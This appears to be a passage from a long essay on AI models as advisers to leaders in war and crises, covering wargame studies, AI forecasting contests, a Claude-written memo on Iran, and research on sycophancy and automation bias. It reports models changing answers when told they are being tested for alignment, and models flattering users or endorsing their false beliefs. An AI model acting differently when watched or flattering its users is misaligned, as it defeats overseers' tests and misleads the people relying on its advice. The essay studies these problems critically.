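Some of the more reassuring evidence comes from training exercises for students in the United States. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) used four exercises, on the Arctic, the Middle East, US-China tensions over Taiwan, and an American wildfire. Groups of students had played countries or organisations, choosing one economic, one security and one political action in each round from lists of three to six options. The researchers gave the same background papers and lists to six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2.

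In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time, and Gemini and Claude matched them most often. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. This was no better than picking at random from lists of three to six options, which would match the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

Solopova and colleagues suggest that agreement between the models and the students fell in the second round because models and people update their strategies differently as a crisis develops. Two features of the study's design could explain the drop more simply. The wildfire exercise, where agreement was highest, had only one round, so it raised only the first-round average. The students also discussed the first-round results before choosing again, whereas the models received a single instruction to decide for every country in both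 rounds at once and had no results to respond to. The drop is therefore little evidence of whether a model would keep up with a real crisis, in which its users would give it new information.

Around a third of the models' explanations for their choices relied mainly on stability and de-escalation, and many others on economics or cooperation with allies. Yet all six models chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first, as the students also tended to do. The stability and de-escalation category is broad enough to include deterrence and the balance of power, so explanations in it are not necessarily peaceful. Another model, GPT-4o, sorted the explanations into categories, and people checked only some of its work.

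A leader should therefore look at the action a model recommends before reading its reasons. In the Greenland game, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro invited dialogue while making clear that unilateral action remained an option. GPT-5.2 described its nuclear strikes as controlled. Diplomats use such language too, and a busy reader could easily take it as a sign that the option was moderate.

### Why the results disagree

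GPT-5.2 took part in both Payne's tournament and the nuclear benchmark. It reached 450 or above in 64 per cent of its games but recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its benchmark answers. Part of this gap comes from counting different things. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players, which makes roughly 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be

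1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47.

A tendency that looks negligible in a questionnaire would therefore appear in almost half of all games. Payne's figure of 95 per cent is much higher, even allowing for the threats it includes, so other causes must also contribute.

Some crisis simulations ask a model to play a leader, while others ask it to advise one. Payne gave the models characters as well as countries. Alpha's president worries about looking weak, while Beta's premier is unpredictable, ambitious and fond of dramatic gestures. A model that plays Beta's premier recklessly may only be following its instructions. In the benchmarks, the model recommends an action for a country and has no character to perform. Payne's set-up is most relevant when a staff asks a model to play the enemy, which could be very valuable, and less relevant when a minister asks for options.

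The options offered to a model also affect its answers. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a small sample of their nuclear questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice, the models chose it in 19 per cent of answers on escalation and 39 per cent on the other subjects. On arms control, all 14 answers that rejected the listed options proposed cooperation with conditions, which the original two options had left out. A model that appears to oppose arms control may therefore favour it on certain conditions. Across all subjects, though, reviewers could match most of the models' alternatives to an option already on the list. Missing options also cannot explain why Payne's models made no concessions, since his list included eight.

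The experiments also define success differently. Payne's players win by gaining territory, while Rivera's design, which Elbaum and Panter reused, scores countries only on how far they escalate. The benchmarks record a single recommendation but not what happens after it. Good strategic advice must both avoid needless war and protect the country's interests, and none of these experiments measures both.

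The language a model reasons in can also change what it recommends. Touchent, cited by Jensen and colleagues, found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Most of the evidence comes from English prompts, so it may not apply to a staff that works in Russian, Chinese or Arabic.

In these experiments, a model's recommendation can change with the country, the wording or the deadline, and sometimes even when the input stays the same. The results don't support a general claim that language models are warlike or peaceful. For a government, this inconsistency may be a worse problem than a consistent bias towards force, which its staff could learn to correct for.

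### Newer models, and models that know they are being tested

No multi-turn crisis simulation using models released since mid-2026 appears to have been published. The closest substitute is a questionnaire in Chupilkin (2026), *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*. It asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to act as a national leader and rate from 0 to 100 their willingness to start a full-scale war to force another government to change its policy. Forecasts described five factors as high or low: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times.

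The average rating was 20.7, so these models generally leaned against starting a war, even when playing a leader. For 17 of the 20 models, the probability of success affected the rating more than any other factor, including civilian deaths.

Chupilkin then repeated the whole experiment with one extra sentence telling the model it was being tested for alignment with human values. The average fell to 7.3, and every model became less willing to start a war. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview dropped from 26.8 to almost zero. Civilian victims became the most important factor for 12 models, mainly because the probability of success and domestic support counted for less.

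The experiment is artificial because it gives no history, alternatives to war or casualty figures, and it reduces a complicated judgement to one score. Chupilkin points out that it also does not show that the models were being deceptive, because a model may simply respond to the extra sentence as a hint about the kind of answer the user wants. The experiment still raises doubt about all the reassuring results, because a model may detect a test without being told, and benchmark scenarios look much more like a test than a minister's question does. Chupilkin recommends that auditors run their questions both with and without a statement of what they are testing, and compare the answers.

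## Whether AI forecasts and analysis improve a leader's judgement

The best case for AI advice starts with forecasting, where predictions can eventually be checked against events. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events, can charge more than $10,000 for a forecast and take a week to produce it. An AI forecast from the company FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. At that speed and price, a leader's staff could put a probability on every serious risk in a plan and update it each morning.

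AI forecasters can also read far more than a small staff. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) reports that a system built by the company Preseen interpreted Ethiopian election results published in Amharic to answer one tournament question. The article's writer works with Preseen. If such systems are as accurate as the best human forecasters on the questions leaders face, and people use the answers well, a leader who ignores them will probably make worse decisions.

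### How to score a forecast

A calibrated adviser can still be useless. If 20 out of 100 crises end in war, an adviser who says "20 per cent" every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a leader tell which crises are dangerous.

The Brier score also rewards telling the dangerous cases from the safe ones. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

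(*p* − *o*)².

If an adviser gives a 70 per cent chance that a strait will close within 90 days, the Brier score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it closes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays open. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way.

Over the 100 crises, the adviser who always says 20 per cent has an average Brier score of 0.16. A second adviser says 80 per cent for 20 crises, 16 of which end in war, and 5 per cent for the other 80, four of which do. This adviser is equally well calibrated but averages 0.07.

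A Brier score means little without a comparison, since anyone can do well on easy questions. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise. A fair comparison requires giving the same questions to forecasters whose ability we already know.

### AI against the best human forecasters

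ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions about events that have not happened yet. Its "dataset" questions are generated automatically from regularly updated statistics, including economic figures and counts of violent events. Its "market" questions come from forecasting platforms and more often concern unusual, one-off events. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the institute in July 2026, reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the British company Cassi, became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

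The comparison's weakness is that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has since only estimated how they would have done on newer questions. It says this estimate becomes less reliable with time, and it planned to collect new human predictions in autumn 2026.

The forecasting platform Metaculus makes a more direct comparison. Each season, ten of its professional forecasters ("Pros") answer the same questions as the bots, and Metaculus compares the Pros' combined forecasts with those of the ten best bots. It hides the Pros' answers so the bots cannot copy them. In the scores below, zero means the two teams did equally well and a negative number means the Pros did better.

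| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest comparison between a team of forecasting bots and a team of human professionals (Pros) is *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed gap about 94 per cent of the time. The Pros still did better individually, taking the top four places. Adding more bots to the team did not help. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, presumably because the weaker bots lowered its score.

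The spring contest had 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. According to Metaculus, the bots did slightly better than the Pros on questions with a numerical answer (3.5) and worse on yes-or-no questions (−2.5) and multiple-choice questions (−5.0). These differences may be luck because the groups are small, with only nine multiple-choice questions. Even with all 99 questions, the bots' true score could plausibly lie anywhere between −4.9 and 2.4, which is consistent with the bots equalling the Pros but doesn't prove that they do.

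On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants. The questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres, how far a hantavirus outbreak would spread and how much Brent crude oil would cost. The cup is a weaker test than the contest against the Pros, since its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. Jeffrey Liang of Texas spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning bot, which beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Almost any government could afford a similar system, including one that can't persuade good analysts to work for it.

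These results suggest that the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. Many of those forecasters use AI for research, so the contests partly compare AI working alone with people working with AI.

### The questions a leader needs to ask

Questions in forecasting tournaments have a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. Some questions within a strategic decision can be set up the same way, such as whether a neighbour will close its airspace by Friday or whether oil will pass a certain price this month. A question like "What will this war lead to?" is much harder to score, because the answer may take years to emerge and people may never agree on it.

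A leader also has to compare what would happen after an attack with what would happen without one. Both are conditional forecasts, meaning probabilities that assume some other event. The leader will either attack or not, so nobody can ever check the forecast for the other choice. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers consulted for the post expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind superforecasters on conditional questions. Cassi replied that it was confident in its conditional forecasts and already sold them to institutions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*. Cassi has a commercial interest in making this claim, but customers with good records could test it.

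A correct conditional forecast can still mislead a leader who is deciding whether to act. A president might ask how likely a strait is to close if he attacks. The forecaster may reason that the president would attack only if the enemy already seemed about to close it, so the forecast will be high partly because of the threat that prompted the attack. The president wants to know how the attack itself would change the likelihood of closure, with everything else held constant. Researchers at the institute are studying this problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. It is uncertain whether skill at such a game carries over to a real war.

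Events further in the future are also harder to forecast. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters were as good at telling which events would happen 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were at 60 days. The cup covers only four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still have an advantage over periods of years, but AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this rigorously.

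AI forecasters are also weak at predicting unprecedented events. Metaculus instructs its own bots that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is sound advice for most questions, and most crises do pass without war, but leaders particularly need warning of the exceptions. The same problem affects forecasts of AI progress, which Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated every year. This may be because they start from historical rates of change, which are a poor guide when the rate is rising.

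### Cheaper prediction and human judgement

A leader with better forecasts still has to decide which goals to pursue. In *Prediction and Judgment*, a paper on AI and war, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue that machine learning makes statistical prediction cheaper, and so makes good data and clear human judgement more valuable. Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, summarises their view that a decision has four parts: data about a situation, prediction from those data, judgement about the best way to act given one's goals and values, and action.

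Suppose that a successful attack would be worth *G* to a leader and a failed one would cost *L*, compared with not attacking. If success has probability *p*, attacking is worthwhile on average when

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

A leader who values success at 10 and counts failure as a loss of 40 should attack only if the probability of success is above 80 per cent. A leader who counts failure as a loss of only 10 should attack at anything above 50 per cent. If the forecast is 65 per cent, the first should hold back and the second should attack, even if both fully believe it.

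The same example shows why prediction can make judgement more valuable. If the only forecast were a vague 30 per cent, both leaders would hold back, and neither would need to work out how bad a failed war would be. When a better forecaster sometimes gives 65 per cent, their decisions depend on that calculation. This argument rests on economic theory, but *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) finds that prediction and judgement reinforce each other only as long as judgement is not too difficult. Governments often go to war without having settled what would count as success, which suggests that they find such judgement very difficult.

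Goldfarb and Lindsay were writing about software that makes predictions, but a language model can also discuss aims. It can prompt a president to define what he would accept as victory, identify a conflict between two of his goals, or describe what a failed war would mean for people he has not considered. Much of judgement is analysis of this kind, and AI reduces the effort it takes. If judgement means working out what is at stake, this weakens their argument considerably.

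AI forecasts are a much weaker reason to doubt a leader's judgement if judgement means deciding how much each thing matters, rather than predicting what will happen, because no forecast can show that a leader puts the wrong value on a soldier's life. A model may still influence that value through what it emphasises. Models' own priorities are also unstable. In Chupilkin's experiment, telling models that they were being tested changed how much weight they gave to civilian victims. A leader who lets a model set the aims may therefore get different aims depending on who wrote the prompt.

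Their point about data is more convincing. They warn that prediction needs good data and clear judgement, and that both may be missing in war. Bots in forecasting tournaments work largely from news and public records, while an autocrat asking about his own army may have only reports from frightened officers.

### The memo on attacking Iran

After President Trump joined Israel in attacking Iran in 2026, Alex de Waal, a research professor at Tufts University, tested what an AI adviser might have told him. In the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, de Waal describes asking Anthropic's Claude to write a 2,000-word memo from the national security adviser to the president, using only public material from 26 February 2026 or earlier. The memo was to set out how Iran would retaliate, and the other possible outcomes, if the US joined an Israeli attack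 that began by killing Iran's supreme leader.

Claude took about four minutes and gave four scenarios:

| Scenario | Probability |
|---|---|
| Rapid political collapse in Iran | 10–15% |
| Prolonged regional war | 40–50% |
| Stalemate, with hardliners in firmer control | 35–45% |
| A deal with factions of the Revolutionary Guards | Near zero |

The memo warned that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz, the main route for Gulf oil, before the military situation became clear. It also said that Israel would accept years of attrition and might prefer the regime's collapse, whereas the United States could not sustain a long Gulf conflict with the strait closed and needed a stable successor government. The memo ended by telling the president to weigh alternatives such as sabotage and sanctions before deciding.

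This is impressive staff work. It addresses who decides when the war ends, which leaders often neglect, and gives numbers where many advisers would write "a serious risk". The warning about the strait also looks good in hindsight, since The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that forecasting companies were later estimating when it would reopen.

This is weak evidence that Claude would have given the same warning before the attack. De Waal confirmed that all the sources were dated 26 February or earlier, but the model's training text may have included later news, which could have helped it pick out the old articles that turned out to be right. Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not solve this problem. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses and other research, cites a paper that found a 52 per cent gap in Brier scores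 when models were asked to pretend they did not know an outcome. Search tools can also let in later information, because they sometimes get an article's date wrong.

The prompt would have helped even a model with no information from after the cutoff date. When De Waal chose the operation and the date, he already knew that the attack had happened, and he asked specifically about retaliation. A president's staff in February might instead have asked how to make the attack succeed.

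There is also nothing to compare the memo with. Iran's ability to threaten the strait was well known, and a competent human adviser might well have given the same warning. De Waal says he doesn't know what Marco Rubio, the national security adviser, told Trump, or whether Trump took any notice. The scenarios are hard to score because a prolonged war could also leave hardliners in firmer control. A single war cannot show whether 45 per cent was the right probability.

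To compare an AI's forecasts fairly with those of its own officials, a government would record both before the event, on the same day and with the same documents, and keep them sealed until the outcome was known. Each question would need a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. Because wars are rare, the test would have to include many smaller questions, such as whether Iran would strike a particular base within a week. Metaculus's experience suggests that even 99 questions might be too few to separate forecasters of similar accuracy. Testers could get faster results from past crises, but only with a model that had finished training before the crisis and had access only to an archive from that time.

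Few public records come close to testing whether AI forecasts improve a leader's judgement. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists dated political forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies side by side, and includes the AI systems' reasons. However, Mantic, one of the AI companies, produced its forecasts on 16 June, while the Metaculus figures date from 11 August, so the community had eight more weeks of news. Any comparison of their scores has to allow for that.

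### Analysts working with and without AI

An accurate AI forecaster may not improve the judgement of the people who use it. *AI forecasting in 2026* summarises the most encouraging experiment, which involved 991 people and found that an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved their forecasts by 24 to 28 per cent. That model is now several generations old, so current models could help more. Experienced intelligence analysts could benefit less, however, because they may already do some of what the assistant suggests.

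*Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) found that financial analysts' forecasts became less accurate when they wrote company reports with an AI platform from the data firm FactSet. The signals in these reports were as informative about the companies as before, which suggests that the AI had not simply filled them with noise. A separate statistical model given essentially the same information did not become less accurate. The analysts probably had more material than they could weigh properly. The study used records from ordinary work rather than randomly assigning analysts to use AI, so other differences could have contributed. If excess material is why their accuracy fell, a leader may also understand less when AI lets staff produce ten times as many briefings.

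Researchers have tested AI less in intelligence work. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of research on intelligence from public sources, describes one system whose citations were 96 per cent accurate. But in a separate evaluation of cyber-threat reports, no model's draft was good enough for analysts when the task was to identify who was behind a complex attack. An official who checks only the citations could therefore approve a badly reasoned report. The survey found no paper that measured whether AI-assisted intelligence made decisions better calibrated, faster or more accurate.

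Researchers know how to run such a study. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) had 167 security analysts look for malicious emails in a queue of 25. One group saw an AI agent's verdicts, while another had the same emails in the same order without them. The researchers included emails that the agent had misjudged so that they could measure whether analysts trusted it too much. They told the first group that the agent was right 80 per cent of the time when it called an email malicious and 95 per cent when it called one safe.

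A ministry could run the same kind of trial with old intelligence files. Emails are easier to judge, since experts can usually agree on which are malicious, but the ministry could at least measure whether officials notice planted errors and change their minds when the evidence changes. If the UAE has measured the equivalent of the 80 and 95 per cent figures for its 32 Cabinet advisers, it could give them to its ministers.

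### When better analysis reaches the decision

Mantic has worked for the British government, so some officials have access to AI forecasts. But Alexander notes that it is hard to get politicians to take forecasts seriously. *Tetlock Among the Machines* suggests that working out how to use forecasts may be harder than making them accurate.

A forecast can change a leader's decision only if it moves his estimate across the threshold at which he would act. If a president would attack at any chance of success above 20 per cent, more accurate analysis that lowers the estimate from 70 to 45 per cent will not stop him, though he might use it to prepare for failure. Asking leaders to state their threshold before they see the forecast would show whether it could change their decision, and would make it harder for them to move the threshold afterwards.

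The analysis also has to arrive while the leader can still choose. Planners had spent months on the Iran hostage rescue by the time Carter approved it in April 1980. A new estimate of helicopter failures would have been far more useful in January, when they could have added aircraft. AI has an advantage here because it can produce analysis quickly.

Whoever delivers a forecast to the leader must not soften it. The KGB officers in London who doubted that an attack was coming were right, but their reports to Moscow did not reflect their doubts. Frightened officials can withhold or soften an AI forecast in the same way. A leader who reads the forecast directly avoids that problem, though he may still reject it or keep rewording the question until he likes the answer.

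A record of an adviser's past forecasting scores would give a leader a better reason to listen. Saddam Hussein could treat his army chief of staff's 1990 warning as one man's opinion. He would have found it harder to dismiss an adviser, human or AI, whose last hundred forecasts he had kept and checked, but he would first have had to want such a record.

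## Flattery, framing and over-trust between leader and machine

A leader who consults a model directly avoids the officials who might soften its answer, but he writes the question himself, and his wording often reveals what he already believes. A sycophantic model may restate that belief in more polished language, and he may then trust the answer more than it deserves. He can also dismiss sound advice because it came from a machine.

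### How training can reward agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy narrowly, as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals it. The trouble can start with the reward model, which stands in for human raters during training. If *r* is the score it gives to an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, the predicted chance that a person prefers *y* to another answer *y′* is

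*F*(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y′*)),

where *F* turns a larger gap in scores into a higher probability. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. If raters lean even slightly towards answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score those answers slightly higher.

Selecting answers with a reward model can turn a slight preference for agreeing with the user into a strong one. One simple method is to draw several draft answers and return the one with the highest score. Suppose that 20 per cent of a model's drafts endorse a user's false belief, and that the reward model always scores these slightly above the honest ones. With one draft, the user gets an endorsement 20 per cent of the time. With eight, the user gets one whenever at least one draft endorses the belief, which happens 83 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). The increase would normally be smaller, because real reward models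 are less consistent and developers usually penalise a model for drifting too far from its starting point.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) examined pairs of answers from a set of human ratings that Anthropic had published. It described each pair by 23 features and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. People also tended to choose truthful answers, so the ratings pushed models toward both agreement and truthfulness.

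Later work has narrowed the finding. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of ratings and found that the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Training on human ratings therefore doesn't inevitably make a model flatter its users. Strategic advice may be one of the areas more prone to flattery, though, because its accuracy is so hard to rate.

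### What an adviser's agreement is worth

Suppose a leader is 60 per cent sure that an attack would succeed, and his adviser agrees with him. How sure should he be now? Let *a* be the chance that the adviser agrees when the leader is right, and *b* the chance that it agrees when he is wrong. His new confidence should be

0.6*a* / (0.6*a* + 0.4*b*).

An independent adviser who is right 75 per cent of the time agrees with the leader in 75 per cent of cases where the leader is right and 25 per cent where the leader is wrong. For a flatterer, the figures are 95 and 85 per cent.

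| | Independent adviser | Flatterer |
|---|---|---|
| Justified confidence after agreement | 82% | 63% |
| Justified confidence after disagreement | 33% | 33% |
| How often the adviser disagrees | 45% | 9% |
| How often it disagrees when the leader is wrong | 75% | 15% |

A leader who treats a flattering adviser as independent overestimates his chance of success. If he would attack only when he put that chance above 80 per cent, the flattery can now take him past that threshold, and he attacks on evidence that should have raised his estimate by only three percentage points.

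A flatterer's disagreement, however, is as informative as an independent adviser's. In this example both are three times as likely to disagree when the leader is wrong as when he is right, so an objection from either should cut his confidence to 33 per cent. The flatterer objects far less often. A leader who knows that his model flatters him should therefore ignore most of its praise and take its rare objections very seriously. In practice he won't know the percentages, and he may be tempted to trust the praise and dismiss the objections.

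### How often models side with their users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared 11 models with people who had given advice online. In one test they used 2,000 Reddit posts about personal disputes in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of these cases on average. The later version in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did.

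The human advisers in these comparisons were newspaper columnists and strangers on Reddit, who risked nothing by being blunt, whereas Saddam Hussein's ministers risked a great deal. A model that contradicts a user in half the cases where he is wrong would be less frank than a good friend, but still much franker than those ministers were.

The count may also miss the kind of flattery that matters most to governments, because it covers only explicit endorsement. Cheng's team points out that a model can implicitly endorse a user's framing of a problem by offering suggestions without questioning it. If a president writes, "The enemy is bluffing. How should we press our advantage?", a competent plan for pressing the advantage would implicitly endorse the claim that the enemy is bluffing, even if it contained no praise. A model can also flatter by disagreeing. If the president wonders whether he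 has been too harsh, it can tell him that his firmness was entirely justified.

Cheng and colleagues also tested how flattery affects people. In their most realistic experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those who got the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to make amends. The flattering answers were also less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's view. In a crisis, the other person is an enemy or ally whose view is usually what the leader most needs to understand.

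A model can mislead a user without stating anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. Suppose the true rule is "any rising numbers", and a participant believes it is "even numbers rising by two". A sycophantic model offers 8, 10, 12, which fits both rules, so the participant grows more confident and learns nothing. A random example such as 3, 7, 20 would expose the mistake. Over three rounds, participants who worked with an ordinary GPT model became 5.4 points more confident on average, and they were less likely to discover the rule than participants who saw random examples. Changes in confidence varied widely, and many participants must have become less confident.

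A general who asks an AI adviser for evidence that a rival's army is weak may receive ten accurate examples of weakness. Checking each example against its source would not reveal that the selection is one-sided.

All these experiments used ordinary people, and most concerned personal quarrels or puzzles. An official with a staff, rival agencies and years of experience might resist flattery better, or might be more susceptible because many powerful people are used to agreement and have less reason to suspect it.

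### Warnings about commanders and presidents

In June 2026, the Chinese army's newspaper, whose articles Lim searched, called AI sycophancy a "severe threat" to military operations, according to Liu Zhen in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. The newspaper blamed training methods and human feedback, and argued that models could confirm commanders' existing choices by distorting assessments and ignoring alternatives. It listed command and control, intelligence assessment and wargaming among the uses at risk.

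This warning is not evidence that a model has misled a Chinese commander. It is interesting mainly because Lim found nothing in the same newspaper about frightened officers feeding false reports to military AI. Flattery by software is easier to discuss, because a writer can blame an algorithm without blaming officers or the purges. The two faults would compound each other if a model flattered a general by drawing on reports that his subordinates had written to please him.

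In the TIME essay *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (2026), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo warns that AI could amplify leaders' biases by "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". Her earlier research suggests that some of those assumptions come from personal meetings. She argues that leaders rely heavily on these meetings to judge each other's intentions and often ignore their own experts' evaluations (Debenedetti, *Q&A*, 2016, an interview about her book *Knowing the Adversary*).

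Suppose a president comes home from a summit convinced that his rival will back down, and tells a chatbot so. The model has no other account of the meeting, so it can only build on his impression or question it. If the model builds on it, it turns a feeling he formed over dinner into an assessment with headings and probabilities, which he can show to his cabinet.

The same research also gives a reason to worry less about flattery. A leader who ignores his intelligence service may well ignore a model too. Flattery would then change few of his decisions, because he would have followed his intuition anyway. The greater harm might be that the people around him find it harder to argue with his intuition once a machine appears to support it.

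### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias can occur even when a model contradicts its user. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested for it in 9,000 adults across nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as its wing and tail shape. An AI system or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could switch. The researchers randomly made the recommendation right or wrong. In control rounds, participants received no advice.

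People who knew least about AI switched their answers after seeing its advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that a little knowledge makes people confident in a technology before they understand its limits. A minister who uses a chatbot every day but has never seen its error rate could be among those most likely to switch. But the rates cover both good and bad advice, so the low figure for the most knowledgeable people might partly reflect good advice they rejected.

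The closest test on future officers is *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. In the trials where the AI was wrong, the estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

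The researchers think military training and education about AI may explain the gap, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also far better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, hardly better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The civilians also took the survey three years before the cadets, in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot.

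Kahn's team also concludes that people refuse good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. It reports that cadets rejected correct AI recommendations in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent. These figures look much too high because they seem to include trials in which the AI merely confirmed an answer the participant had already got right. A cadet who kept that answer would count as having rejected the advice. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so five easier rounds for each of 236 cadets should produce about 524 trials with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9). The analysis includes 516, which is nearly all of them.

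Rejecting sound advice is also dangerous. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Horowitz and Kahn describe the opposite error in 2003, when faulty identification by the Patriot missile system and a habit of relying on its automatic settings contributed to two accidents that killed three people.

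The cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing, while civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn's team sees the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trust based on a description is well calibrated only if the description is informative, and in the experiment both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be wrong. A supplier could therefore increase a general's trust in a system just by describing it as extensively tested.

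Surveys of military attitudes are mildly reassuring. Kahn's team cites work by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow that found people trusted AI in theory but held conservative views about its proper use and oversight. These attitudes may not hold under pressure in a command centre, however. Cadets identifying aircraft are also in a very different position from a cabinet discussing war. Horowitz and Kahn describe their task as work for fairly junior personnel, not for elites in the White House.

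Better advisers may make people less careful. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with a tool that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A more accurate tool can still lead to fewer mistaken decisions. If an adviser is wrong 20 per cent of the time and its users catch half the errors, 10 per cent of decisions rest on a mistake. If a better one is wrong 2 per cent of the time and its users catch only a tenth of the errors, the figure is 1.8 per cent. The better adviser is clearly preferable unless its few errors fall in the rare crises that matter most, where forecasting systems are weakest.

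Presenting software as a colleague may also reduce checking. The Russian business site Incrussia describes research by Emma Wiles of Boston University and the Boston Consulting Group, in which managers examined documents much less carefully if they believed that an AI agent had written them. They missed errors in work attributed to an "AI employee" that they noticed in identical documents attributed to a person. About a third of the companies in a related survey called AI agents team members. The UAE has gone further by announcing an AI member of its Cabinet. The title may be harmless, but ministers should know that it could lead them to check the system's work less carefully.

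### An adviser that pushes its own view

A model that never flatters can still mislead a leader if it argues well for a wrong position. In a June 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans. If this also holds when a model disagrees with a leader's expert advisers, the advisers could lose the argument even when they are right.

Evidence of AI persuasion may not carry over fully to a leader, who has interests of his own, people who can warn him, and usually more than one conversation in which to change his mind. But an AI can be persuasive without having a secret motive. Models already differ in how readily they recommend escalation, and Chinese models follow their government's limits on what they may discuss. A persuasive model would make such tendencies harder to notice, because it would give good reasons for each recommendation.

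Flattery and stubborn bias also call for opposite responses. A flatterer's answer changes with the leader's opinion, while a biased adviser gives the same answer whatever the leader thinks. To the leader, that consistency looks very much like honesty. The leader can tell whether a frank adviser is right only from a record of past forecasts.

### What might keep an adviser honest

The Decoder reports that in the Science study of flattery, neither a neutral, machine-like tone nor telling participants that the answer came from an AI reduced the effect. People apparently respond to the agreement itself, so a warning label on a minister's chatbot would probably achieve little.

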